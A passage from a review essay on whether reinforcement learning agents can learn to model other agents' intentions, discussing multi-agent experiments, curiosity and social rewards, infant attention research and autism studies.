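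Matiisen and colleagues tried three remedies. Shuffling the agents' order at the start of each episode worked best. Without shuffling, each agent receives its partners' positions as a list in a fixed order, so it can learn a rule like "the first one on the list goes to landmark 2". Shuffling makes such rules useless, and shuffled agents did about as well with Sheldons as with each other. Using a single network for all three agents made them worse as a team but better with Sheldons. Ensembles, in which several versions of each agent take turns during training, improved the team's own score, but the agents still did worse with Sheldons than with each other. Perhaps the versions were too alike, since nothing in training led any of them to behave like a Sheldon.

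The shuffled agents also gave the best evidence that agents had learned something about intentions from reward, because with the original agents a probe could score well by always predicting the favourite landmark. Linear probes on the first hidden layer of an agent's network predicted which landmark a partner would end up at with 50–70% accuracy, against 33% by chance. They did worse on the raw observations, so the network had made this information more explicit. However, the probes beat chance at the first step, before the partners had done anything to reveal their aims, when the layout was almost the only information available. Aru and colleagues, who include three of the original authors, later acknowledged that such agents might be relying on the starting positions without inferring anyone's goal.

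### Varied partners

Matiisen and colleagues thought the real solution was to train agents with as wide a range of partners as possible, but they saw no general way to produce that range automatically. In two recent studies, researchers instead chose by hand how the partners would vary, and the results were encouraging.

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) uses the game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and score by delivering soup. The learner's partners differ in how fast they do each of two jobs. A partner might act every second time step when filling the pot but only every tenth when serving. The learner is not told these speeds, but it decides which job its partner does. It has a recurrent network, a network with memory, and is rewarded when soup is delivered. Early in training, it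 is also rewarded for actions such as putting onions in the pot. These extra rewards help it learn to cook but do not depend on who its partner is.

Learners trained with varied partners made more soup with unfamiliar partners than learners trained with a single partner or learners without a memory. The learners with varied training also tended to give each partner the job it was faster at. Linear probes could decode the partner's speeds from the learner's memory, with increasing accuracy as the episode went on. In another experiment, a partner with the opposite strengths took over halfway through, and the learner switched the jobs and recovered. Even when learners could not see their partner, they delivered 9.43 soups per episode after varied training, compared with 5.8 after training with one partner and 1.08 without a memory.

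Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained learners with the full range of partners but gave the learners no control over who did what. These learners' memories held less information about their partners' speeds than the memories of learners trained with only one partner. Training with many partners did not lead learners to track their partners' abilities when they could make little use of that information.

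This is better evidence than the food contest, because most of the test partners were new, although two of the five test speeds had also occurred in training. The probes' baseline was random noise, which is easy to beat, and an untrained network would have been a stricter one. The differences between the training conditions are more convincing. But speed is an ability, not something the partner sees, wants or believes, and an agent could learn the speed of an inanimate object in much the same way.

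*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to mindreading with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. A player gets more reward by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both get more if both cooperate than if both defect. Agents that each learn to maximise their own reward often end up defecting, even over many rounds. Weis and colleagues had their learners play half of their 100-round games against another learner and half against simple opponents drawn at random. A simple opponent is defined by its probability of cooperating in the first round and its probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The learner is not told which kind of opponent it has.

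Under these conditions the learners came to cooperate. They defected if they trained only against another learner, or if they knew from the start whom they were playing. Weis and colleagues traced why this extra information makes cooperation collapse. A learner that meets unknown opponents has to work out during the game how each one plays and adjust to it. This makes the learner open to extortion, in which the opponent steers it into cooperating while keeping an unfair share of the reward. When two learners try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation. A learner that already knows its opponent has no need to adjust during the game, so the opponent cannot steer it.

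Weis and colleagues used two algorithms, one that learns from reward alone and one that also learns to predict the sequence of moves and rewards. Both led to cooperation, so reward can teach an agent to infer how a stranger behaves, given enough variety. Agents would not do best against many of the random opponents by simply copying their last move, a strategy that Aru and colleagues had warned can work well in games like this. Against an opponent that always cooperates, for instance, defecting every time earns more. However, the simple opponents have no goals or beliefs, and an agent can learn everything about them by estimating five probabilities.

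In both studies, the partners differed in a way that changed the learner's best move, and the learner had to discover this difference during the episode and had a memory to store it. Teaching level 1 perspective-taking this way requires partners that differ in what they can see, such as a short-sighted one and one that often looks over its shoulder, and a reward that depends on the difference. Teaching agents about false beliefs would require some partners not to see the food being moved. Other researchers still prefer to give the learner the answers directly. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), which also uses Overcooked, trains a network to recognise a partner's intentions using labels such as "intends to pick up an onion".

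### Learning from experts

Varied partners are of little use to an agent that gets too little reward to start learning. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain the problem with a novice that has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, and gets no reward until it arrives. An expert in the same room does all this in front of it. Many reinforcement learning methods make actions more or less likely according to the reward that followed them:

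∇J = Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) Rₜ

Here ∇J is the direction in which to change the network, π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability that the agent gave to the action it took at step t, and Rₜ is the total reward after that step. If the novice does not reach the goal, every Rₜ is 0, so the sum is 0 and the network does not change, even though the novice has watched a perfect demonstration. Methods that learn the values of actions have a similar problem, because all the values fall towards zero and a network can output zero without representing the door.

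Ndousse and colleagues therefore also trained the novice to predict what it would see next. The error is the average of |sₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ₊₁|, where sₜ₊₁ is the next view and ŝₜ₊₁ is the prediction. When the expert opens the door, the novice's prediction is wrong, and the error changes the network even though the reward is still 0. To predict the next view well, the network also has to predict the expert's movements, although no label marks the expert as an agent.

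They tested this in a world with three identical tiles, which agents have to visit repeatedly in a hidden order. The first tile always gives +1. Every later tile gives +1 if it is next in the order and −1.5 if it isn't. There are two possible orders, so a random guess at the second tile has an expected reward of ½ × 1 − ½ × 1.5 = −0.25. A skilled agent should accept this risk, because it then knows the order for the rest of the episode. A beginner that keeps making mistakes learns to avoid the tiles. Agents also change colour from red to blue as they collect rewards, so a beginner can see who is doing well.

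All five runs with reward alone got stuck at one tile, even with experts in view. Every run with the added prediction but no experts got stuck there too. With both the prediction and experts, most runs outscored the experts, and the rest failed completely. In the successful runs, the novices waited while an expert lost reward finding the order, then followed it.

Learning to anticipate the experts does not fully explain the novices' success. Ndousse and colleagues included a good control, in which the network had to reconstruct its current view instead of predicting the next one. Reconstruction doesn't require anticipating the experts, but it also helped, although they report that prediction helped more. Part of the benefit therefore came from having something to learn when there was no reward. How much more prediction helped is uncertain, because there were five runs of each kind and some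 failed completely.

The novices' skill carried over to new worlds. Ndousse and colleagues moved them to a version with four tiles, which has six possible orders, and to two larger worlds with walls, each with new experts. The novices followed the new experts and did better than agents that had trained alone or by imitation. But they had come to depend on experts and hardly explored when alone. Training them alone in three-quarters of the later episodes fixed this. Agents trained without a penalty for wrong tiles did not learn to rely on experts, since they could find the right order by trial and error.

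An agent can do all of this by following whoever is blue. The expert's path shows the novice where to go, so the novice does not have to represent what the expert knows or wants. The experiment is more useful for showing that an agent trained on reward alone can fail to learn from others even when doing so would earn it more reward, and that a fairly general extra signal can fix this.

### Do these failures count against "Reward is enough"?

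Silver and colleagues hypothesize that abilities will arise from rewards that have no obvious connection to them. An agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects, for example, might eventually have to learn about tides, build tools, and persuade people to help. They explicitly exclude the weaker claim that an ability can be induced by rewarding it directly, such as by giving points for correct answers to the Sally-Anne task. Their main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go from a reward for winning and mastered openings, tactics and endgames along the way. But both players in Go see the whole board and both want to win, so AlphaZero's success provides little evidence about mindreading.

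Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), objected that the hypothesis is "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and is supported by repeated assertions that observed solutions are consistent with it. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argued that maximising reward does not explain social intelligence or most of the other abilities on the list. *Scalar reward is not enough* accepts that a single reward could produce learning and imitation, but treats social intelligence as a matter of several objectives. Competing agents must weigh their immediate aims against the effect of their actions on their opponents' later choices, and partners with different needs must find a compromise they all accept. The point about competition is unconvincing, because a discounted sum of future rewards already includes the losses from an opponent's later retaliation. The point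 about partners is better, but it is more about how a group should settle its differences than about whether one member can learn what another wants.

Roitblat's complaint has some merit because the paper makes two claims that need different evidence. Its hypothesis is about which behaviour earns the most reward, and its conjecture is about whether powerful agents will learn that behaviour in practice.

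The failure with Sheldons does not count against the hypothesis, since nothing in the agents' training rewarded them for coping with such partners. Silver and colleagues predict that an agent will learn robust behaviour when it cannot know in advance which strategies others will follow, and the results with varied partners support this prediction. The novices that ignored the experts do not count against the hypothesis either, because learning from the experts would have earned more reward, as it did for the successful agents. But those novices are weak evidence about the conjecture, since a standard algorithm missed this reward in all five runs. The evidence is weak because Ndousse and colleagues used small networks and designed their world to discourage trial and error. A larger world might offer more small rewards along the way, or more distractions.

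The food contest shows how much the two claims differ. If a curtain stands between the dominant and the food in one episode in 1,000, an agent that avoids all food the dominant faces will wait and get −10 in that episode, when it could have got 999. The loss of 1,009 points averages out at about 1 point per episode, or 0.2% of the 494.5 it could otherwise expect. The agent with the highest possible reward understands curtains, so in principle the reward is enough. In practice, the learner discovers its mistake only if it goes for the food in one of these rare episodes, contrary to everything it has learned. If curtains appear in one episode in 10, the loss rises to about 100 points per episode and the learner has 100 times as many chances to notice it. A label for whether the dominant can see the food would correct the learner every time a curtain appeared, whether or not it went for the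 food.

Silver and colleagues respond to the worry that reward carries too little information. They allow an agent to use other signals, such as predictions of what it will observe, and to learn by watching others, provided that these serve to maximise reward. On this reading, the novice that learned to predict its next view illustrates their hypothesis. This defence is fair, but the designer must still find out which other signals an agent needs.

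## Directing attention and curiosity towards other agents

A cheap signal to add to task reward is a bias in what the agent looks at. An attention bias carries no information about what anyone sees or wants, and it leaves the learner's goal alone. It changes the data. Take a household robot that learns by predicting the next frame of its own video. It tries to reduce its average error,

E = Σₖ pₖEₖ

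where pₖ is the share of the video that shows things of kind k (people, furniture, curtains) and Eₖ is the average error on them. If people fill 2% of the video, the robot gets 72 seconds of them an hour. If its camera turns towards people whenever there are any about, and the share rises to 50%, it gets half an hour. The robot is still only predicting the next frame, but mistakes about people now account for much more of the error.

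Curiosity is a less direct way to draw an agent's attention towards other agents. It still adds to the reward, but the designer doesn't have to specify what a person looks like. The designer instead hopes that other agents will be the most interesting things in the environment.

### What newborns look at

Aru and Vicente base their case for such biases on what newborns prefer to look at. Macmillan's *Newborns’ preference for faces* describes a test with two images made of the same elements, only one of which resembled a face. Italian newborns looked at the face-like image for nearly twice as long, and Canadian babies with an average age of 53 minutes had the same preference. According to *Face Orientation and Motion Differently Affect the Deployment of Visual Attention*, newborns prefer upright faces, whether still or moving, drawn or real.

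Psychologists disagree about whether this is a preference for faces as such. *Face preference at birth* reports experiments that support both sides. Newborns preferred patterns with the parts in the right places for a face, but they also preferred patterns whose level of detail suited their poor eyesight. *Why Faces Are Not Special to Newborns* suggests that several general biases in early vision together produce what looks like an interest in faces. A baby in a cot gets more practice with faces either way, but the difference matters more for a robot, because general biases favour faces only where few other things fit them. For example, a robot that turned towards anything with more detail in its upper half might spend a lot of time looking at the fronts of cars.

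Torabian and Grossman (2023), in *When shapes are more than shapes*, extend the list of newborn preferences to eyes, gaze direction, the movement of living things and shapes that start moving by themselves. Infants also prefer speech to other sounds, by a medium-sized margin across 38 experiments with 791 infants. The evidence on living movement is mixed. Experimenters usually show it as a point-light display, a few dots that move like the joints of a body. *Three Months-Old’ Preferences for Biological Motion Configuration and Its Subsequent Decline* describes two-day-olds who preferred a walking chicken made of dots to a rigid moving object and to the same chicken upside down. They did not prefer it to a scrambled version, so they were probably responding to how the dots moved rather than to the shape of a body. *Four-Day-Old Human Neonates Look Longer at Non-Biological Motions* (Méary,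 Kitromilides and colleagues, 2007) reports the opposite preference with a single dot, and suggests that unnatural motion surprised the babies. That may be right, but if a long look can mean either interest or surprise, almost any result would fit the claim that newborns prefer living movement.

The most disputed claim is that the preference for faces exists before birth. Reid, Dunn and colleagues (2017), in *The human fetus preferentially engages with face-like visual stimuli*, shone three red dots through the mother's abdomen and moved them slowly to one side, five times in a face-like triangle and five times with the triangle inverted. They used ultrasound to count how often each fetus turned its head towards the dots, and subtracted how often it turned away. The average score was 0.77 for the face-like triangle and 0.08 for the inverted one (p = 0.005). This is a moderate effect of about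 0.47 standard deviations, based on 39 of the 83 fetuses they examined.

Scheel, Ritchie and colleagues (2018), in *Methodological problems in a study of fetal visual perception*, identified three problems that they thought cast doubt on the conclusion. Reid's group stood by it in *Response to Scheel et al* (2018), and said the best test would be for another laboratory to repeat the work. Irene Ronga and colleagues have since come close to doing so. *Fetuses show preference for face-like patterns* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that their 60 fetuses, at 26, 31 and 37 weeks, moved their eye lenses towards the face-like pattern more often. But *Effects of maternal mental health on fetal visual preference* found that responses at 33 weeks varied with the mother's anxiety and depression, which earlier studies had not controlled for. Designers can leave this dispute to psychologists, because an agent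 can have a detector from the start, whatever age humans get theirs.

### From moving objects to hands, and from hands to gaze

In *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) tested how far one crude bias could take a program in learning to recognise hands. Infants learn to do this within months, even though hands are small, constantly change shape and rarely stand out in a picture. The program received ordinary video without labels, and its built-in bias was to detect when something that moves changes something that was still.

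It worked as follows:

1. The program divides the picture into cells of 30 by 30 pixels and looks for "mover" events. A cell has to be still for two seconds, motion has to flow in and out again within a second, and the cell then has to be still for another two seconds but look different from before. A hand taking a cup off a table sets this off. Someone walking past the table does not, since the table looks the same afterwards.
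2. It cuts out the patch of picture around each event and follows it for two seconds, to collect more views of whatever caused the change. It treats 2,500 of these patches as examples of one kind of thing and 2,500 neighbouring patches as examples of something else. About 65% of the first set show hands.
3. It trains a detector on the two sets. When this first detector marks something as a hand it is right 97% of the time, but it finds only 2% of the hands in the video, mostly those gripping objects.
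4. It widens the search with two methods that supply each other with examples. One recognises hands by their appearance, and the other traces a path from the face through other parts of the body. An arm can lead to a hand in an unfamiliar shape, and a familiar-looking hand can turn up at the end of an arm in an unfamiliar pose. After three rounds the detector did nearly as well as one trained on hand-labelled video.

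The same events then supply labels for gaze. People tend to look at an object just before they touch it and as they do so. At the start of each mover event, the program finds the face in the picture and draws a line from it to the place where the event happened. It stores this direction with the image of the face. Given a new face, it finds the ten most similar stored faces and averages their directions, with the closest matches counting most. Ullman and colleagues trained it on videos of seven people and tested it on an eighth, repeating this for each person. Its accuracy approached that of two human observers who saw the same images. (They left out images where the face detector failed or where both observers were wrong by more than 30 degrees, so the test was somewhat easier than real life.)

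The bias greatly increased the share of patches that showed hands. When the program chose its 2,500 patches by general motion instead, only 16.8% showed hands. Choosing by features typical of people gave 1.8%, by visual salience 0.5%, and by a general-purpose object finder 0.2%. The wrong patches among the mover events probably did little harm because they varied, whereas the hands resembled one another. But the other methods date from 2012 or earlier, and a modern network might find hands in unlabelled video without the bias.

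Ullman and colleagues also trained a detector on video from cameras close to two adults' heads, which showed the wearers' own hands. At the same 2% level, the detector was right only about 15% of the time about other people's freely moving hands. For hands handling objects, its precision never reached 5%. Wearers see their own hands from behind, and this view doesn't look much like the hands of someone across a table.

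SAYCam and BabyView are collections of video from cameras on young children's heads. Because the child has already chosen where to point the camera, a network trained on this video inherits some of the child's attention bias without having one of its own. *Free viewing biases for complex scenes in preschoolers and adults* mentions, for example, that children between 3 and 30 months look more at hands when the people in a scene do more complicated things with them. But a head camera records where the head points, and the child's eyes may be pointed elsewhere. The network also cannot call out to the mother in the video and see whether she answers, so it could learn much more about what people look like than about how they respond.

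A ready-made face detector also helped the program, as did the videos, which totaled about 65 minutes, came from a fixed camera and mostly showed a few actors facing it. The program outputs a direction across the picture, so it cannot determine whether a screen hides the cup from the person looking that way. That would take a further step, but a program that has found the face and the line of gaze has most of the information it needs.

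### Rewarding curiosity

Curiosity is more general than a mover detector, which works only for events that its designer thought of. The simplest version rewards the agent for its own prediction errors, on the assumption that it has the most to learn where it predicts worst. BOLD's *What AI researchers can learn from children's learning* explains that a robot that seeks out uncertainty may end up watching the static on a broken television, because static never becomes predictable. Rewarding novelty has a similar weakness, since every pattern of static is new.

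The usual remedy is to pay for learning progress,

r = L(θ_old) − L(θ_new)

where L is the prediction error, θ_new is the network as it is now, and θ_old is an earlier version of it. Suppose the error on some rustling leaves was 10 and is still 10, while the error on a parent's face has fallen from 8 to 6. An agent paid for error watches the leaves, because 10 is more than 6. An agent paid for progress gets 0 for the leaves and 2 for the parent.

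Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, asked whether this is enough to draw an agent's attention to other agents. Their learner sits in the middle of a room and can only turn. Spheres surround it, arranged so that it can see only one kind of behaviour at a time. Some spheres stay still, swing back and forth or drift at random. Others behave like animals or people, visiting objects, chasing each other, copying each other's movements, or hiding when the learner stares at them. The spheres have no faces or limbs, so the learner can tell them apart only by how they move.

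It matters how old the earlier network is. A version from one update ago predicts almost exactly what the current one does, and the difference between them is mostly noise. Kim and colleagues therefore used a running average,

θ_old ← γθ_old + (1 − γ)θ_new

with γ at 0.9995, so the old network moves only 0.05% of the way towards the new one at each update. They call this γ-progress. Learners with this reward turned to the lifelike spheres early on, watched them far more than the others, and lost interest once they could predict them.

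In *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, Doyle, Shader and colleagues (2023), whose team overlaps with Kim's, then gave a curious learner a body and a caregiver. If the learner points at the caregiver for five time steps, the caregiver starts a game of hide-and-seek. Pointing at one ball makes the caregiver roll it over, and pointing at another makes the caregiver throw it around the room. The learner gets no reward for playing. The table compares the two experiments.

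| What the reward pays for | Stuck on random motion, out of 8 worlds (Kim and colleagues) | Final prediction score with three random spheres; random looking = 1 (Kim and colleagues) | Episodes in which the learner started a game (Doyle and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ-progress | 0 | 13.79 | 14% |
| Progress since a recent version | 0 | 2.46 | 42% |
| Novelty | 4 | 0.85 | 91% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 7 | 0.76 | 87% |
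| Prediction error | 8 | 0.59 | 73% |
| Nothing (random actions) | 0 | 1 | 39% |

The ranking nearly reverses between the two studies. Learning progress was the best reward for a spectator surrounded by noise, but the worst for a learner that had to start the interaction itself, where it did worse than acting at random. Two differences between the worlds could explain this. Kim's world, unlike Doyle's, has spheres that move at random forever, and these keep attracting learners rewarded for novelty or prediction error. In Doyle's world, the learner has to hold a point before anything interesting happens. A reward for learning progress gives the learner little reason to try that, because the learner can't make progress on a game that hasn't begun, whereas a reward for novelty favours trying anything new. If this explanation is right, a designer might start with novelty and switch to learning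 progress later, but neither team tested that.

Even in Doyle's world, prediction error had its usual effect. Learners with that reward mostly used the person to get a toy. They asked her for the rolling ball and then batted it back and forth between their own arms, where its motion stayed hard to predict.

In Kim's experiment, the learners came to watch agents without being told to, but the design helped them. Nobody marked the lifelike spheres, but the learner received the positions of the spheres in view as numbers rather than pictures, and its network had a separate part for each group of spheres that affect one another. A single network for all the spheres had failed. The designers had therefore already decided which spheres belonged together, which is a good part of recognizing a chase. Kim and colleagues also measured prediction from only the best five of ten runs, which overstates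 the performance of a method whose runs vary a lot.

What they learned is somewhat relevant to mindreading. The test for the sphere that visits objects put the objects in new places, much as the infant experiments on goals swapped the cups. A learner that had memorised the sphere's path would fail, so a good score requires using the objects' positions to predict where the sphere will go. But a rule such as "it goes to each object in turn" would be enough to make those predictions.

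*Deep Curiosity Loops in Social Environments* (Barkan, 2018) shows how much a curious learner's attention depends on its surroundings. A learner rewarded for prediction error alone watched sitcoms and came to pick out faces and hands, because those are most of what moves in a sitcom. The producers had supplied the attention bias by pointing their cameras at people. With the same reward, a learner watching a tree would presumably pick out leaves.

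A responsive caregiver has a similar effect. In a second experiment, Doyle and colleagues varied how often the caregiver responded, from 1% to 99% of episodes. Learners with responsive caregivers became much better at predicting the balls and the caregiver in lively scenes, and only slightly worse at predicting them in quiet ones. Learners with unresponsive caregivers mostly explored their own bodies.

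### Finding out who responds

People also differ from leaves and balls in that they respond to what an infant does, and an infant can detect this without knowing what a person looks like. In 1972 John Watson gave two-month-olds a mobile that turned when they moved their heads. After four days they were cooing and smiling at it. Javier Movellan and Watson later sat ten-month-olds opposite a robot with a box for a head. For some infants, the robot made a sound when the infant did. The others heard a recording of the same sounds, played regardless of what they did. Infants in the first group vocalised five times as much and looked where the robot turned its head.

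One of them made seven sounds in 43 seconds and paused after each as if waiting for a reply. Butko and Movellan (2010), in *Detecting contingencies*, asked whether this was a sensible way to find out if the robot was responding. They modelled a learner with one microphone and one loudspeaker, and rewarded it for being less uncertain about whether anyone was answering. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

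H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the probability that a responsive agent is present. H is 1 when p is one half and 0 when the learner is sure that an agent is present or sure that none is. The reward at each step is −H.

A simplified example shows how the update works. (The numbers are invented.) Suppose that if someone is responding, the learner hears a sound within two seconds of its own call 80% of the time. If nobody is, it still hears one 20% of the time, from traffic or a radio. It starts at p = 0.5, calls, and hears something. By Bayes' rule,

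p = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

and the uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.72. A sound after the next call raises p to 0.94 and cuts the uncertainty to 0.32. Silence after the next call would put p back to 0.5 and the uncertainty back to 1.

If the first call had gone unanswered, p would have fallen to 0.2, and the uncertainty would also have been 0.72. The learner therefore gets the same reward for discovering that it is alone as for discovering that another agent is present.

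Butko and Movellan's learner started with only a 1% probability that a responsive agent was present. In the simplified example, four answers in a row would raise this to 72%, and six would raise it to 98%. The full model is harder because the learner must also work out how noisy the room is, which it can do only while silent. The best strategy was to call, wait for longer than a reply would take, and call again only when the learner was much less sure about the reply period than about the background. With an agent that always answered, the learner called about every 5.9 seconds, close to the baby's average of 5.8.

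A learner that considers only the next moment never calls, because its own voice briefly drowns out other sounds at the microphone. One that looks about ten seconds ahead can learn to take turns through standard reinforcement learning. After 60,000 simulated calls, equivalent to 200 a day for ten months, it was within 0.5% of the best possible performance. A real robot using the best strategy needed three or four calls to detect a responsive person in an ordinary noisy office.

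The match with the baby is less impressive than it sounds, because it rests on a single infant whose video was particularly striking. Butko and Movellan also based the timing of replies on only four people. As engineering, the result is solid, and it gives an artificial agent a simple way to decide which things are worth modelling as agents. It will mistake automatic doors for agents, as the two-month-olds did with the mobile. Once the learner is sure, its reward is at its maximum, so it has no reason to continue the conversation, whereas infants do continue, perhaps because they enjoy being answered.

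### Where to put the bias

A designer can bias the input, the sampling or the reward.

Biasing the input means pointing the camera at other agents or processing that part of the picture in more detail. This is simple and doesn't change the goal, but an agent can focus on faces without learning what they predict. If the camera holds a close-up of a woman's face while she glances at a cup and reaches for it, the video shows her eyes moving but not the cup. The network may learn to recognise her very well without learning what her glance predicts. Ullman's program avoided this because every example of gaze linked a face to an event elsewhere in the picture. To test for the problem, the designer can cover the faces in some test videos. If the network predicts people's next actions just as well, it has not been using their faces.

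Biasing the sampling means recording everything but training more often on the parts with other agents in them. In the food contest, for instance, the agent could train more often on the rare episodes with a curtain between the rival and the food. This helps only if the agent went for the food in some of those episodes, because replaying the others will not show that it was safe to do so. Oversampling also distorts frequencies. If a robot finds someone behind a door one time in 100, but half of its training examples have someone there, it will expect someone there far too often. The standard correction is to multiply each example's error by its true share divided by its share in training, here 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for the examples with people. Applying this correction to the whole network removes most of the extra weight the designer wanted to give people, so it makes more sense to apply it only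 to the part that predicts how often people appear.

Biasing the reward, through curiosity about other agents, is the only one of these approaches that gives the agent a reason to seek them out, but it is also the only one that competes with the task. Food in the contest is worth 1,000 points and an episode lasts up to 100 steps, so if watching the rival gave 20 points a step, the agent could get 2,000 points without ever eating. Rewarding learning progress limits this problem because, unlike a fixed reward for looking at faces, it runs out when there is nothing left to learn.

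Whichever the designer chooses, the comparison needs a control condition with the same bias towards moving objects that aren't agents, such as a swinging pendulum or a ball on a track. Without one, the designer can't tell whether an improvement came from looking at agents or from looking at moving things of any kind.

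## Adding social reward

Infants seem to enjoy being answered, and a designer can give an agent something similar by adding a term to its reward:

r = r_task + λ r_social

Here r_social depends on another agent's presence, attention, response or approval, and λ is its weight. Unlike a reward for learning progress, a social reward can continue indefinitely, so it can keep an agent interested in people for longer but also compete with the task for longer.

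### Is company rewarding in itself?

An infant might enjoy company for its own sake, or might have learned to enjoy it because milk often follows the sight of a face. If the enjoyment is entirely learned, a designer has little reason to add a social reward, because an agent that depends on people for its task reward should learn to value them anyway.

Vernetti, Smith and Senju (2017), in *Gaze-contingent reinforcement learning reveals incentive value of social signals in young children*, studied this in 64 children aged about three and 64 adults. Half of the participants saw two women on a screen, one on each side of a picture of a television. When the participant looked at one of the women for 0.4 seconds, she began to move. One woman smiled, said "hello" and turned towards the television, while the other frowned, grumbled and turned away. Looking at one woman always led to six seconds of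 a cartoon, and looking at the other led to a blank screen. The cartoon came with the smile for some participants and with the frown for others. The other half of the participants saw coloured discs instead of women, with a cheerful or gloomy sound and an arrow that turned towards or away from the television.

Children whose cartoons came with the smile chose correctly more often than chance from the eleventh of 40 trials on. Those whose cartoons came with the frown clearly did so only in trials 21 to 30. Adults were also slower with the frown. With the discs, it made no difference which one came with the cartoon.

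Vernetti and colleagues think that people have learned to expect good things after a smile. They argue that if children simply liked the smile, those in the frown group would have drifted back to the smiling woman over time, and they did not. This argument is weak. Suppose a smile is worth 1 point and a cartoon 5. In the smile group, the right choice brings both, for 6 points, and the wrong one brings neither. In the frown group, the right choice brings only the cartoon, for 5 points, and the wrong one brings the smile, for 1. Both groups should end up choosing the cartoon, but the frown group should take longer because the difference is smaller. This is what happened. An inborn pleasure in smiles therefore predicts much the same result as a learned expectation, which three-year-olds have had plenty of time to form.

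The evidence from infants is thinner. *Contributions of face processing, social anhedonia and mentalizing* explains infants' preference for social stimuli by treating these stimuli as rewarding from birth, but a reflex could make newborns look at faces without any pleasure. Watson's two-month-olds are more informative, because the mobile they smiled at had no face and no association with feeding. This fits Heyes's view that the pleasure of causing a response is inborn. If she is right, a designer should reward the agent for getting a response rather than for seeing a face.

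### Autism as a partial natural experiment

According to the social motivation theory of autism, autistic infants find social contact less rewarding, so they pay less attention to people, learn less from them and end up weaker at mindreading. If this is correct, autism shows roughly what happens when λ is lowered. Unruh and Mosconi (2026) point out in *Reward processing differences in autism* that, in other theories, difficulties with mindreading come first and help cause the social differences.

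Some evidence fits the theory. *A Developmental Social Neuroscience Perspective on Infant Autism Interventions* (Dawson, Rieder and Johnson, 2023) reports that by six to eight months, infants later diagnosed with autism attend less to faces, eyes and voices. In *Impaired Learning of Social Compared to Monetary Rewards in Autism* (Lin, Rangel and Adolphs, 2012), adults chose between slot machines that gave either dollars or pictures of smiling faces with friendly voices. When the reward was faces, autistic participants picked the best machine 85% of the time, compared with 96% for the other participants. When the reward was dollars, the autistic participants did at least as well as the others. Both groups rated the smiling faces as equally pleasant, so the autistic adults apparently liked the social reward as much but learned from it more slowly. However, each group had only ten people.

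Brain imaging has given mixed results. *Motivation from Agency and Reward in Typical Development and Autism* concludes that just over half of the studies support the theory. A meta-analysis that Unruh and Mosconi describe found that autistic people had weaker responses in parts of the brain's reward network while waiting for a social reward, but stronger responses in other parts while looking at it.

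The differences in reward also extend beyond social rewards. Some studies have found weaker responses to the prospect of money, and others stronger responses to objects connected with a person's special interests. There are also differences in things other than reward. Dawson and colleagues list differences in movement and in sensitivity to touch and sound by six months, and a reliable slowness to shift attention by 12 to 14 months. An infant who is slow to look away from a toy will see fewer faces, no matter how much it likes them.

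The causation could also run the other way, with difficulty in predicting people making them less rewarding. In *Simulating interaction*, Vernetti, Senju and colleagues (2017) let toddlers set videos in motion by looking at them. The 14 toddlers who later received an autism diagnosis looked and smiled at predictable social responses much as other toddlers did, but behaved differently when the response of the woman in the video varied from one trial to the next.

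Vikram Jaswal and Nameera Akhtar object to the theory more fundamentally. *Anti-ableism and scientific accuracy in autism research* (Bottema-Beutel, Kapp and colleagues, 2023) summarises their case. Many autistic people say they do want relationships, and behaviour that looks like a lack of interest can have other explanations. Social motivation also depends partly on how other people interpret and respond to someone's behaviour, so it is not simply a quantity inside one person. On the apparent lack of interest, *Measuring the value of social engagement in adults with and without autism* reports that autistic adults placed less value than non-autistic adults on films of people looking straight at them, but the two groups did not differ on films without direct gaze. The autistic adults may have been avoiding eye contact rather than people. Bottema-Beutel and colleagues add that several studies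 that tried to raise the value of social contact with the hormone oxytocin had null or negative results.

Autism is weak evidence about what social reward does, because it involves many other differences too. The slot-machine and video studies did not test mindreading either. Dawson and colleagues review trials that come closer to a real experiment, in which caregivers were coached to respond more closely to their infants. In one trial with 103 one-year-olds, 3 of 45 children in the coached group had an autism diagnosis at age three, against 9 of 44 in the other group, but coaching had no effect on how attentive the infants were to their caregivers. In a smaller trial, the difference in diagnoses ran the other way, with 4 of 27 in the coached group against 2 of 26 in the other. A simulation can test the effect of social reward better by reducing the reward for faces and changing nothing else,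 as modellers of gaze following have done.

### Rewarding influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward an agent for affecting what others do. The reward for agent k is

c = Σⱼ D_KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) ‖ p(aⱼ | s) ]

The first probability is how likely partner j is to take each action, given what k has just done. The second is that likelihood averaged over everything k might have done instead. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first is from the second.

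Suppose that two agents reach a fork. Agent k is equally likely to signal left or right, and its partner follows the signal 90% of the time. Averaged over both signals, the partner's choice is 50/50. When k signals left, the choice moves to 90/10, and k receives

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats

A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. If the partner ignored the signal, k would earn no reward. The reward doesn't depend on whether the left path leads to food or over a cliff, so k also earns 0.37 for misleading its partner.

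Jaques and colleagues tested the influence reward in two games, Cleanup and Harvest, where agents collect apples and a group does best if its members cooperate. In both games, groups of agents with the reward collected more apples than groups of standard agents. In one game of Cleanup, an agent learned to move only when it was going for an apple. When it moved, a partner could work out that there was an apple outside the partner's own field of view.

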